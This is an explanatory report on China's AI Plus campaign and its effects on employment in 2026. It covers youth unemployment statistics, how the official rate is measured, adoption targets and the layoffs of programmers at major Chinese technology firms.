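# China's AI Plus campaign and its effects on jobs in 2026

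## The August 2026 report and the job market it describes

The AI Plus initiative is the Chinese government's programme to spread artificial intelligence (AI) through the economy and society. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025 in Document No. 11, which includes targets for how widely people and firms should use AI. China's economy was also growing slowly, for reasons that have little to do with AI. When a Chinese programmer or translator loses work in 2026, it is therefore unclear whether AI caused the loss and whether the campaign hastened it.

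On 24 August 2026 Fortune carried an Associated Press report, *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026), that ties the job losses to both. Chan and Fu interviewed four people about their own work: Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues; Du Qinchun, a part-time translator in Chengdu; Wang Zhicheng, a former scriptwriter for children's educational videos; and Yang Zheng, a chemistry teacher who sees no threat to his job. They also quote five analysts and academics, and mention the makers of short video dramas, postal workers who sort parcels (humanoid robots now do a little of this) and the millions of people who deliver food.

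The August 2026 report says that AI, supported by government policies, is reshaping the job market and that stories like Fei's are increasingly common. It also quotes a weaker claim from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who said that because the Chinese government is so keen to spread AI, the technology "may get into different domains more quickly" than in other countries.

The report's evidence is weaker than its opening suggests. Chan and Fu do not name Fei's employer or quote the company on why it cut the jobs. They report that Fei's boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders, and that the layoffs came two weeks later. These events are equally consistent with a company that replaced programmers with software and one that was short of money, had already decided to cut jobs, and wondered whether AI could make up for the lost staff. Fei thinks AI can replace mid-level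 coders in most cases, but his informed opinion about the technology does not prove his employer's motive. In Wang's case, the parent company laid off about half of its 13 scriptwriters, for reasons Chan and Fu do not give, and Wang then resigned.

The report's later claims are more cautious. Delivery robots are only "potentially threatening" to couriers, and the large technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs "partly due to AI", with no estimate of AI's share. The most striking figure, a fall of about 75% in live-action short dramas in the first quarter of 2026, comes from unnamed Chinese media reports and refers to the number of series, not jobs. PBS ran the same text under a milder headline, *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026), which is closer to what the interviews support.

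The link to the government is even weaker, because no subsidy, official order or adoption target appears in any of the four workers' stories. The closest thing to a measurement of AI's spread is a figure from the market research firm IDC. In 2025, 47.5% of industrial enterprises said they used AI models and agents (software built on a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself), up from 9.6% in 2024. That figure doesn't measure how many people those firms employ, and some of the rise probably came before the State Council issued Document No. 11, with only four months of 2025 left.

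### A weak job market, above all for the young

Chan and Fu put overall urban unemployment at around 5% and youth unemployment, covering ages 16 to 24, at roughly triple that. Both figures hold up, though "triple" is slightly low. July's youth rate, the latest available when they published, was 17.9% (Yicai, *国家统计局发布2026年7月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). In August it rose to 18.9%, matching the highest rate since the National Bureau of Statistics adopted its current method, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). It then fell to 18.0% in September (China News Service, *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026) and 17.2% in October (TMTPost, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026).

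| 2026 | All urban | Ages 16–24 | Ages 25–29 | Ages 30–59 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | 5.2% | 17.9% | 7.2% | 3.9% |
| August | 5.3% | 18.9% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| September | 5.2% | 18.0% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| October | 5.1% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.9% |

The rates by age leave out students. For people aged 30 and over, a group that includes Fei, the 40-year-old programmer, the official rate in the last column did not change in these four months. The overall rate averaged 5.2% from January to October, the same as in 2025 and below the government's ceiling of about 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

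Most of the movement in the youth rate is seasonal. It climbs in July and August, when new graduates start looking for work, and falls as they find jobs. In May it was 15.6%, an 11-month low, just before what China Daily's *Pro-hiring policies yield jobs* (2026) called a record wave of college graduates. Xiao Ning, head of the statistics bureau's population and employment department, said the rate climbed less in the summer of 2026 than the year before, China News Service reported. If AI had suddenly cut entry-level hiring across the whole economy in 2026, the climb would probably have been bigger. This is only weak evidence against such a shock, since AI could have reduced graduate hiring in a few occupations while other employers hired more.

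The 18.9% youth unemployment rate of August 2026 is a record only within the series published since January 2024, which excludes students, so comparisons with earlier years need care. The previous series, which included them, reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the bureau stopped publishing it. The first figure in the new series was 14.9%. Some economists warned at the time that the change made the number hard to assess, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024).

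There are plenty of reasons besides AI for a poor job market. Output grew 4.5% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, up from 4.3% in the second, and the government's growth target for the year, 4.5 to 5%, is its lowest in decades. IANS's *Weak consumer demand, investment dip drag China's economy* (2026) also reports that fixed-asset investment (spending on buildings, machinery and infrastructure) fell 7.2% in the first nine months and that retail sales barely grew in September after inflation. Investment in real estate development fell 20.6% over the same nine months, according to Xinhua's *China's investment in real estate development down 20.6 pct* (2026). The housing slump has also reduced household wealth, and Chan and Fu write that people who fear for their jobs are spending less. Wu (2026) writes in *China's youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist*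 that wars and geopolitical conflict abroad are a further burden on young job seekers.

The number of jobs also depends on which industries grow. Zhang (2026), in *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*, an article on the October figures, cites input-output models, which trace how demand for one industry's products creates work in others. In these models, a given amount of output supports clearly fewer jobs in high-technology industry than in real estate or services. A country that builds fewer flats and more advanced electronics will therefore tend to need fewer workers, even if no machine has taken over anyone's tasks. Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, made a similar point to Chan and Fu, that China's technology industries may be highly productive and still create few new jobs.

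### How the official rate is counted

A steady unemployment rate does not show that AI is leaving workers alone. The reason lies in the definitions.

Until 2018 the main official measure was registered unemployment, which covers only people who sign up at a public employment agency. It was a poor guide. More than 20 million migrant workers lost their jobs in the financial crisis of 2008–09, and the registered rate barely moved, as South China Morning Post's *China unemployment rate* explains. The main measure since then has been a monthly survey in which interviewers visit a sample of homes. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Explanatory Notes on Main Statistical Indicators* define the rate as

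unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed),

with both groups taken from urban areas. An employed person is anyone aged 16 or over who did at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the reference period, or who has a job and was temporarily away from it. To count as unemployed, a person without work must have looked for a job in the past three months and be able to start within two weeks. Everyone else falls outside the calculation.

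The questionnaire for Beijing, in the National Bureau of Statistics' *北京市劳动力调查制度* (2024), shows how the survey would classify a programmer who loses a job in May and starts driving for the ride-hailing app Didi. The interviewer calls between 10 and 15 June and asks whether the programmer worked for pay for at least an hour between 3 and 9 June, including odd jobs. The programmer did, so the interviewer skips the questions about job search and moves to those for people with work. One of these gives Didi drivers and food couriers as examples of people who earn their living from orders they get from an intermediary. The survey records the former programmer as an employed driver but not the previous occupation, because only people without work who want a job and could start soon are asked about their last occupation.

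In a hypothetical labour force of 1,000 people, 51 are unemployed, which matches October's rate of 5.1%. Ten programmers then lose their jobs.

- If all ten look for work and find none, the rate rises to 61 in 1,000, or 6.1%.
- If all ten give up looking, they drop out of both parts of the fraction, and the rate is 51 in 990, or just under 5.2%.
- If all ten take up driving, the rate stays at 5.1%.

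The one-hour rule follows the International Labour Organization's standard, which statistical offices in many countries apply. Most employed people in China work more than an hour a week, and employees of enterprises averaged 48.3 hours in October, according to Zhang. A programmer who now drives full-time does have work, but has lost the old occupation, usually the employment contract, and often much of the pay, and the unemployment rate doesn't measure those losses.

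The survey does collect some of the missing information. Interviewers ask people who work under 40 hours whether they want more, and they ask about last month's earnings, but the manual reserves the earnings data for the bureau's internal analysis. Interviewers also ask people without work why their last job ended. The listed answers include retirement, dismissal and the closure of the business, but not automation or AI, so a coder whose employer replaced the whole team with software would most likely be recorded as dismissed.

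China's urban workforce also numbers in the hundreds of millions, so a tenth of a percentage point is several hundred thousand people. Even if AI accounts for all of the tens of thousands of jobs that the technology giants have cut or restructured, the effect could be too small to show up in figures rounded to a tenth of a point.

### Five kinds of effect

Losing a job to AI is one of several things that can happen to a worker, and most of the others show up even less in the official unemployment rate.

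- Displacement is the loss of a job or of paid work because a machine now does the tasks. A game studio dismisses two illustrators and produces their pictures with an image generator.
- A hiring slowdown is a fall in new recruitment while existing staff keep their jobs. A software company keeps all forty of its programmers and takes on no graduates this summer.
- Lower pay for the same work can come without any dismissal. A translation agency halves its rate per page because its clients can now get a rough version for nothing.
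- Changed tasks leave the worker in the same job with different things to do. Wang, while still a scriptwriter, used AI for brainstorming and for checking facts.
- New jobs are paid work that exists because of AI. Du, the translator, has extra work for the time being helping to train a translation model.

One person can experience several of these effects. Du has gained work from AI and also told Chan and Fu that pay in translation has fallen by more than half over the years. Of the five, a hiring slowdown is the most likely to show up in the published unemployment figures, because it affects young people, whose rate the bureau reports separately. Even in that rate, it is hard to separate from the effects of the graduation season and the weak economy.

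One question in every case of lost or worsened work is whether AI caused the change. An employer's explanation helps but does not settle the matter, because adopting AI sounds better to investors than running out of orders. Stronger evidence would be that a firm whose business has not shrunk now uses software to do the same tasks with fewer people.

The other question, which only arises if AI played a part in the change, is whether the government's campaign sped it up. Answering it means comparing what firms did with what they would have done without the campaign. Chan and Fu themselves write that the Chinese technology giants cut jobs much as their American rivals did, and the American companies had no AI Plus initiative. For such jobs, the campaign can at most explain why cuts came sooner or went deeper. Its influence should be easier to trace where officials paid for the machines, issued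 the permits to run them or told a state-owned company to install them.

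## What the AI Plus initiative asks for, and why

Document No. 11 is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), an instruction to ministries and provincial governments that runs to about ten pages in English. It covers six fields:

- science and technology, including AI tools for laboratories and product development
- industry, a heading that takes in factories, farms and services
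- consumption, from AI assistants to cars, phones and household devices
- people's livelihoods, which here means work, schooling, health care and culture
- governance, including city management, public security and environmental monitoring
- global cooperation, mainly open-source AI and help for poorer countries

The document's usual verbs are "promote", "encourage", "support" and "explore". It sets no quotas for private companies, provides no budget, and has no penalty for employers who carry on as before, so it did not require Fei's company to replace any programmers. It lists service industries where the State Council wants AI agents in wide use: software, information, finance, business, law, transport, logistics and trade. Programmers and couriers work in these industries. Another passage calls for more cultural content made with AI's help, which is closer to the work of scriptwriters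 and actors. Translation doesn't appear, although Du says translators' pay has been falling for years.

The initiative calls for the penetration rate of new smart terminals and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with AI built in, such as connected cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. By 2030 the "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth. By 2035 China should have fully entered an age of intelligent economy and smart society, though the initiative sets no numerical target for this goal.

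The 70% could be a share of people, households, firms or devices sold. *Intelligent everything*, an analysis by the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, found no guidance on how officials will measure it. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took it to mean 70% of people in China. If devices count, people replacing their old phones could meet much of the target. Manufacturers shipped over 100 million AI phones, AI computers and similar devices in 2025 (Zhu and Zhang, 2026, *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%*), and officials expect AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026. A family that buys such a phone may move the country closer to 70% without any employer changing anything, so the campaign's best-known number is a poor guide to how much work the government wants machines to do.

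### The clause on jobs

The initiative covers employment in one paragraph of its section on people's livelihoods. The State Council wants AI to create new jobs and to help people in existing ones. It wants employers to try new ways for people and AI agents to share tasks, and to use agents where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. It also promises strong support for AI skills training so that people can start businesses or find new jobs.

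The paragraph ends with the risks, which officials should assess. They should also "guide innovation resources toward areas with high job creation potential" to soften the effects on employment. The text doesn't define innovation resources, but research grants and computing power are obvious examples. A city with money for one project might then choose a company that hires nurses and makes software that lets them look after more patients at home, over one whose software replaces call centre workers.

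The two full English translations differ on the risk assessment. In the version from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, officials use AI to assess employment risks, which gives the government a forecasting tool. In the version from Geopolitechs, they assess the employment risks of AI applications, so somebody is supposed to look at what an AI system will do to jobs, perhaps before an employer installs it. The second reading fits the rest of the sentence better, since the sentence's stated purpose is to reduce harm to employment.

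The duty is weak under either translation. The paragraph names no agency to carry out the assessments, sets no date, and doesn't specify what should happen if an assessment predicts heavy losses. Employers don't have to wait for the results. The 70% target is also vague, but it has a number and a deadline.

The jobs clause is also in tension with the list of service industries. The list includes software and law, which are not dangerous occupations, and it applies to them whether or not employers are short of staff. A city can follow Document No. 11 equally well by promoting agents that draft contracts or by sending robots into mines. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates the campaign, has encouraged both. In July 2026 its official Wang Ruomeng gave priority to dangerous, dirty and tiring work, Zhu and Zhang report. In November Wang praised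 agents that review contracts, file customs and tax declarations and assess insurance claims, according to National Business Daily's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026).

### How a national target reaches a city

Ministries turn the document into plans for their own industries. In January 2026 eight of them, led by the industry ministry, issued one for manufacturing, according to IDC. CSET's translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, lists goals for 2027 that include 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical application scenarios and 1,000 benchmark enterprises. None of these four targets is for jobs. An application scenario is a particular workplace task for which a company uses AI, such as spotting scratches on a car door.

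The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the initiative and extends AI from manufacturing further into services, with models and strategies for each industry, Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* reports. Wang said the NDRC will start with individual scenarios such as mining, work at height and disaster relief, then use pilot bases to solve problems that firms in an industry share, and write more detailed rules for each sector, according to Yicai. The pilot bases offer companies computing power, models and data that they would otherwise have to find themselves. China has more than 30 of them, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). The one in the eastern city of Jinan specialises in industrial software and plans 20 demonstration scenarios.

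The government has more direct control over companies it owns. According to Zhu and Zhang, the NDRC has pushed state-owned enterprises to open over 1,000 scenarios to AI. Gulf Times reports that during the March 2026 parliamentary session, state-company executives told state television that AI would bring major restructuring. These companies have traditionally offered some of the most secure jobs in China.

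The government of Chongqing, a large municipality in the southwest, issued its own plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), on 13 December 2025, less than four months after Document No. 11. It aims for a penetration rate above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and above 80% by 2027, ten points more than the State Council asked for. The published version, which the city shortened, gives neither a starting value nor a way to measure the rate. Because nobody has defined the measure, officials who have to report 70% within about a year have a strong incentive to choose a generous definition.

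The rest of the plan is more precise, dividing the work into 15 tasks and naming the departments responsible for each. The executive vice-mayor convenes the group that coordinates them, the city's finance bureau pools funds, and districts may add their own support. Chongqing will also select and publicise the most successful applications. The plan's rewards are recognition and money for projects. It includes no bonus for officials who reach the target and no stated punishment for those who miss it, so the pressure on them comes from having their department listed next to a task.

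A single line about accounts gives state-owned companies a stronger incentive. When the city assesses their performance, it counts any AI investment booked as research spending as profit. Suppose a company would earn 100 million yuan but spends 10 million on AI, all booked as research. Its profit drops to 90 million, but the assessors add the 10 million back and judge the managers on 100 million. If the system later saves 6 million yuan a year in wages, the savings add to its profit. If the managers had spent the 10 million on more staff instead, the assessors would have added nothing back.

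This rule, which comes from the campaign itself, makes AI cheaper for managers than labour, at least on paper. The four workers' stories in Chan and Fu's report lack this kind of evidence. However, the rule applies only to companies owned by one city, and only to the part of their AI spending that qualifies as research. The plan gives no figures on how many companies have used it.

Chongqing's version of the jobs clause is also more concrete than the original. The human resources bureau and the economy and information commission are to monitor employment at key firms, look for new occupations such as data engineering, and train the registered unemployed. The monitoring suggests that city officials, too, understood the clause to be about the harm AI might do. The training will miss many of the people affected, such as programmers who now drive for Didi, because they aren't registered as unemployed.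 The same paragraph asks the departments to steer companies towards products for flexible work and for "super individuals", meaning people who use AI to do alone what used to take a team.

Other money goes to whole industries. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), a survey of Chinese economists' writing on the subject, reports that state support for AI-made video and other content includes grants and subsidies. Document No. 11 itself lists government purchasing, state investment funds and rules that tolerate failed trials. Those rules matter to cautious managers in public bodies, who might otherwise avoid AI for fear of being held responsible for a failed project.

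### What the adoption figures count

If the campaign is working, AI use should be rising, and officials and analysts do publish large numbers. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47.5% | Industrial enterprises that deploy large models and agents | 2025 | China Daily, from IDC |
| Over 70% | Business scenarios with AI in the leading smart factories | 2025 | Xinhua |
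| Over 30% | Larger manufacturers that use AI technology | First half of 2026 | Xinhua |
| 34.2% | AI adoption in "key scenarios" at larger manufacturers | First half of 2026 | Economic Daily |
| 10.6% | Larger manufacturers that use large models to renew their business | End of September 2026 | Economic Daily |
| Over 80% | "Overall penetration" of AI in key industries | July 2026 | Zhu and Zhang |

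IDC's figure rose from 9.6% in 2024. China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution* reports that the share of firms using the technology in several parts of their operations rose from 1.7% to 35%. Policies older than Document No. 11 may have contributed to both increases, because China has had a national AI development plan since 2017.

IDC's finding that 47.5% of industrial firms were deploying large models conflicts with official statistics from a year later. Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) reports that 10.6% of manufacturers were using large models to renew their business in September 2026. The official statistics cover firms "above designated size", which means annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, according to Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026).

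Some of the gap could come from the question, because a company may deploy a chatbot without renewing anything. But that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since 35% of IDC's firms used the technology in several areas at once. The sample is a more likely explanation. China Daily doesn't say how many companies IDC asked or how it chose them, and a technology research firm may well hear mostly from large companies that already buy a lot of software. One in ten is probably the better estimate for ordinary Chinese factories.

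The 80% figure comes from the NDRC, which has not published a definition with it. Wang gave it in July 2026, and Xinhua was still reporting "exceeded 80 percent" in December, with no sign of a new measurement. Xinhua's August article *人工智能激活力 “新”意盎然促发展* (2026) reports both this figure and the figure of over 30% for larger manufacturers, so the two must measure different things.

Both figures could be true if they are weighted differently. If only the three biggest firms in an industry of ten use AI, and they make 80% of the output, adoption is 30% by number of firms and 80% by output. The NDRC may have used a similar weighting, chosen industries where AI was already common, or counted any firm with a single AI tool. Without a definition, its figure is not much use for judging the campaign, and it doesn't measure how many workers do their jobs differently.

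Xinhua's *AI-driven innovation empowers China's industries* (2026) attributes the figure of over 70% for leading smart factories to the industry ministry. According to the August article, China had 15 factories of this grade, out of more than 56,000 that had reached at least the basic grade. These 15 are showpieces, so they are a poor basis for estimates about industry as a whole.

None of these is the rate in Document No. 11, which concerns smart terminals and agents. Economic Daily puts the number of people using generative AI at over 700 million, about half of China's population of 1.4 billion. China would still be well short of 70% in 2026 by that count, but it has already passed 70% by the NDRC's figure for key industries.

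In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, attributes the low figures in manufacturing to factories' need for strict reliability and good data, the differences between production lines, and the high cost of projects. Yang considers these bigger obstacles than the models themselves. Government targets don't remove any of them, though the pilot bases could reduce the cost.

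Even a well-defined adoption rate would not show how AI affects jobs. At the Daqing oilfield in northeast China, an AI system has replaced 82.3% of manual inspection work, according to Xinhua's August article. The oilfield describes this as a better structure of employment, but Xinhua doesn't report whether the inspectors retired, moved to another department or lost their jobs. A glass-fibre maker in Shandong province reports that output per worker-hour rose by 13%. If its sales also grew by 13%, it needs the same hours of work as before, but if sales stayed flat, it needs about 11.5% fewer. In a year of weak demand, the second outcome is more likely for many firms.

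### Why the government wants this

The main economic reason for the initiative is to raise productivity. For decades China grew by building more factories, roads and flats, but each additional yuan of investment now yields less. Several of the economists in Farquharson's survey hope AI can get productivity growing again. Weak demand has also squeezed companies' margins, and AI could lower their costs. They would want to cut costs even without the campaign, which is another reason not to attribute every job that software replaces to the government.

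Chan and Fu write that the government also wants an edge in its technological rivalry with the United States. Document No. 11 doesn't name the United States, but Chinese commentators on the campaign openly compare the two countries. Li Shupin of the China Center for Information Industry Development, a state research institute, told Economic Daily that the American approach starts from breakthroughs in basic technology and depends on a few leading companies, with most of the benefits going to software and services. Li thinks China should compete by putting AI to use, because it has nearly every kind of factory, a huge market and many places to try things out, and can improve the technology by applying it. On this view, China would lose its advantage if it adopted AI slowly, which helps explain why the targets focus on spreading AI use and have such early deadlines.

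The AI Plus initiative also follows a successful model, the "Internet Plus" campaign that the government launched in 2015. That campaign put shops, taxis and restaurants online, and AI was only its eleventh sub-item, according to Geopolitechs. The best-known products of Internet Plus were Didi and the food delivery apps, which needed more drivers and couriers as more customers used them. An AI agent that reviews contracts doesn't need more lawyers as its use grows. The jobs Internet Plus created are therefore weak evidence that AI Plus will create jobs on the same scale.

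The government's last reason is the ageing population. Gulf Times reports that about 300 million people will retire within a decade, which threatens pension budgets and leaves fewer workers. Officials hope AI will make up for some of the missing workers and create new jobs. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Gulf Times in March 2026 that the government appeared to put AI adoption ahead of addressing job losses in advance. The October 2026 guidelines have since called for caution in labour-intensive industries.

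### Prasad's objection and the ageing reply

Eswar Prasad expects AI to raise productivity across the board, but he told Chan and Fu that the campaign's effect on employment could be severe, and that it would worsen already weak job growth and harm social stability. Their report includes no data to test this forecast.

Many economists in China share the worry. Farquharson found that nearly all of those surveyed expect AI to hit employment hard in the near term, but there was no consensus about the long term. Some describe a spiral in which people who lose jobs or pay spend less, companies sell less, and companies then replace more workers to save money. Cai Fang, a labour economist, has written that job losses often come before job creation and outweigh it. Alicia Garcia-Herrero of the bank Natixis expects lower wages and higher youth unemployment, according to Gulf Times.

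The counterargument is that China will soon have too few workers, so machines will fill the gaps. Xuenan Cao, a professor at San Francisco Bay University, told Chan and Fu that by 2050 China will have fewer than two working-age adults for each retiree, compared with more than 2.5 in the United States. Cao said automation could partly offset this.

The projection is a sound reason to develop AI, but 2050 is 24 years away. Fei, who is 40, will be 64 by then, and a 22-year-old who graduated in 2026 will be 46. The government wants AI agents in wide use by 2027 and nearly everywhere by 2030, so any job losses would come long before the shortage Cao describes.

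The nearer figure of 300 million retirements over the next ten years strengthens the reply. That averages 30 million a year, while about 12.7 million people graduated from university in 2026. If every retirement opened a post that a graduate could take, employers could leave 17 of every 30 posts empty and still have one for each graduate. The real margin is smaller because young people without degrees look for work too. Still, on numbers alone, China could automate a good deal of work in that time without running out of jobs for the young.

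Graduates won't necessarily fill the jobs that retirees leave. Many of those jobs are on farms, building sites and assembly lines, and few graduates studied for such work. Youth unemployment reached 18.9% in August 2026 even though the wave of retirements had begun. The weak economy explains part of that, but the figure also shows that retirements don't reliably create jobs for young people elsewhere. Farquharson notes that graduate numbers are still rising, and ageing can reduce demand for services as well as the supply of workers.

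When automation makes up for ageing, it can also reduce openings for graduates. Suppose an insurance office has 30 clerks and three retire. Instead of replacing them, the manager buys an AI agent that assesses claims. The office has offset ageing as the government hopes, and no clerk has lost a job, but three graduates who would have started there now have to look elsewhere.

Whether that does harm depends on where it happens. In mines and on power lines, where the work is dangerous and recruits may be hard to find, filling an empty post with a machine does young people little harm. In software, finance and law, it removes the jobs that many of them trained for. The jobs clause in Document No. 11 seems to favour using machines for dangerous, hard-to-fill work such as mining. Chongqing's accounting rule doesn't distinguish between these kinds of work, so a state-owned company there gets the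 same credit for a robot that inspects cables as for software that does the work of a junior accountant.

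## Programmers

Chan and Fu report that Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked whether AI could replace human coders. Until recently, Fei had doubted that AI could program perfectly, but his bosses thought it came close enough. He is now taking a career break and making short videos about ordinary people's lives, but the videos don't earn him a living.

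Chan and Fu don't give the date of the layoff, the company's line of business or the number of staff it kept. They also don't say whether all 160 were programmers. If some worked in sales or accounts, a coding tool can't explain why they were laid off.

The link to AI is an inference from the order of events and Fei's account of what his bosses believed. The timing is slight evidence against AI having prompted the layoffs, because choosing 160 people and budgeting for their severance usually takes longer than two weeks. Even if management had already decided to cut jobs, AI may have affected how many, since a manager who thinks, even wrongly, that software can cover for missing staff will cut more readily.

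### What coding agents do

A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, finds the relevant files in a company's code, edits them, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Earlier chatbots mostly suggested code that the programmer then had to fit in and test.

Li Chuan, who joined Baidu as a graduate in 2025, saw this change within about a year. He was a front-end engineer, who built the parts of an app that users see. According to Ren (2026), in *AI 砍掉的第一批大厂人*, an investigation for the technology news site 36Kr, nobody mentioned AI in Li's job interviews, and programmers then used it much like a search engine. Early in 2026 he tried Claude Code, an agent from the American company Anthropic. It needed two or three rounds of instructions for complex tasks that took some Chinese models five or six. In April the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.1, a cheaper model that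 Li considered a full substitute. He decided that his job was in danger, and in May he was on the layoff list.

A team at Tencent has built a production line for fixing bugs in the company's apps. An AI agent writes the fix, a programmer checks it and clicks "confirm", and the new code goes into the app. Ren reports that about half of the fixes are correct. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to fix a bug by hand and 15 minutes to check the agent's fix. Fixing 100 bugs by hand would take 100 hours. With the agent, the programmer would spend 25 hours checking fixes and 50 hours fixing the remaining 50 bugs by hand, for a total of 75. In this example, an agent that is right half the time saves a quarter of the work, and the saving grows quickly as the agent improves.

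In May, the head of one development department at Alibaba told every team to build an agent that would take requests directly from product managers. Programmers may change the agent but not the code it writes. The head also hinted that by October the better teams would take over the weaker teams' agents.

Fei may consider mid-level coders replaceable because of how software work is usually divided, though Chan and Fu don't report the reason. A senior engineer decides how to build a system and is responsible when it fails, while a mid-level coder spends more of the day turning a settled design into working code, which is what agents do best. Shujing He, the Plenum analyst, told Chan and Fu that people whose roles are narrowly concentrated in software development may face a greater risk of displacement.

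People in the industry disagree about whether AI threatens junior or senior programmers more. Lin Yue, a back-end engineer (one who writes the code that runs on a company's servers), lost his job at the travel company Ctrip a year after graduating. He told Ren that juniors are the obvious people to lay off, because older staff know the business and so know what to ask an AI to do. A commentator quoted by Asia Times claims that AI has reduced Tencent's need for senior engineers who plan and coordinate. Ren's cases also include Cang Shu, who handled nearly all of his team's core projects at Meituan and was due for promotion in 2026.

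Together, these accounts point to every rank, so rank is probably a poor guide to who is at risk. The type of work looks more useful. A personnel manager at an internet company told Ren that front-end developers and the developers who write tests were hit first, because bosses no longer think their work takes much skill. In May, Alibaba set up groups in which front-end, back-end and test engineers all become "full-stack" engineers, who do all three jobs. Meituan began merging front-end and back-end work in June. One person with an agent may now be able to build a new feature that once passed through three specialists.

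Tencent has reported a 20% gain in research and development productivity, with 90% of its engineers using its coding tool CodeBuddy, according to Parameter, a financial news site. With the same amount of work to do, a 20% gain would leave about 17 of every 100 engineers surplus. The figure dates from late 2025 and the tools have improved since, but it makes some much larger claims hard to believe. IANS's *China's overworked tech force now faces mass AI-driven layoffs* (2026), for example, relays the assertion that one AI agent can replace 100 people.

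### What the headcounts show

Alibaba's staff numbers are the most detailed. In the table, the March figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Asia Times, those from 2024 onwards from Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), and the two December figures from Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (HKG:9988)* (2026). Alibaba (2026) gave the last figure in its results for the June quarter.

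| Date | Alibaba employees | Change since previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | 254,941 | |
| March 2023 | 235,216 | −19,725 |
| March 2024 | 204,891 | −30,325 |
| December 2024 | 194,320 | −10,571 |
| March 2025 | 124,320 | −70,000 |
| December 2025 | 128,197 | +3,877 |
| March 2026 | 131,462 | +3,265 |
| June 2026 | 132,165 | +703 |

The fall of 70,000 happened in a single quarter. Asia Times attributes the drop in the year to March 2025 mainly to sales of subsidiaries. Selling a company removes its staff from Alibaba's headcount but doesn't itself end their jobs. The headcount has risen since then, including in the months when coding agents became good enough to worry Li.

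Tencent's workforce also grew 5.7%, from 108,823 employees in September 2024 to 115,076 a year later, according to Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3*. The company reported its productivity gain over roughly the same period. Morningstar's *Tencent Holdings Ltd*, an undated company profile, lists 115,927 employees in one copy and 114,848 in another, so there is no sign of a deep net cut.

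The Portugal News (2026) reports that Baidu's workforce shrank by nearly 7% in 2025. ByteDance is privately owned and, unlike the listed companies, doesn't publish annual reports.

According to screenshots posted on social media in May, Meituan would cut up to half of its product roles by the end of June. Meituan denied this, according to Chen (2026), in *For China’s tech workers, AI ‘optimisation’ sounds like ‘unemployment’*. The denial does not rule out a smaller overall cut, and Ren found large cuts in individual departments. Cang's team has almost nobody left, and a staff chat group for the department that recruits new users has lost about half of its several hundred members.

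Total headcounts don't show what happened to programmers, because they include salespeople and warehouse managers and leave out many contractors. They are also net figures, so if Alibaba dismissed 3,000 front-end developers and hired 4,000 people for its cloud and AI businesses, the total would rise by 1,000 despite the layoffs. Something like this may be happening. Ren describes severe upheaval at Alibaba's map and travel services, while the company's spending on product development rose by half in the June quarter, to 22.5 billion yuan, partly because it spent more on research and development staff.

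### The figure of 130,000 layoffs

IANS's *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition* (2026) gave a much larger number in July, reporting that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Meituan and Baidu had together laid off more than 130,000 people in 18 months (a lakh is 100,000). IANS, an Indian news agency, took the figure from the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror and repeated it from the same paper in August.

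The Daily Mirror's breakdown, as IANS reports it, starts with Alibaba, whose headcount fell from about 194,000 to 128,000. Those are the company's totals for December 2024 and December 2025. The drop of 66,000 is about half of the 130,000, and the sale of subsidiaries in early 2025 more than accounts for it. Alibaba added almost 4,000 people from March to December 2025.

The breakdown next lists nearly 10,000 job cuts at Baidu. If a cut of nearly 7% in 2025 came to that many, Baidu would have had over 140,000 employees, more than Alibaba, but it is much smaller than that. The 18 months may include time outside 2025, but the cuts in that time would have to be far larger than those of the whole year. The breakdown also includes 12,000 planned job cuts at JD.com, which isn't one of the five companies.

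This leaves over 50,000 layoffs at Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan with no breakdown, and Tencent was growing for at least part of the time. These companies may well have laid off tens of thousands of people, as Chan and Fu write, but 130,000 is not a usable estimate. Even if it were right and everyone on the list were a programmer, it would equal about 1.6% of the 8.09 million people who worked in software and IT services in 2021.

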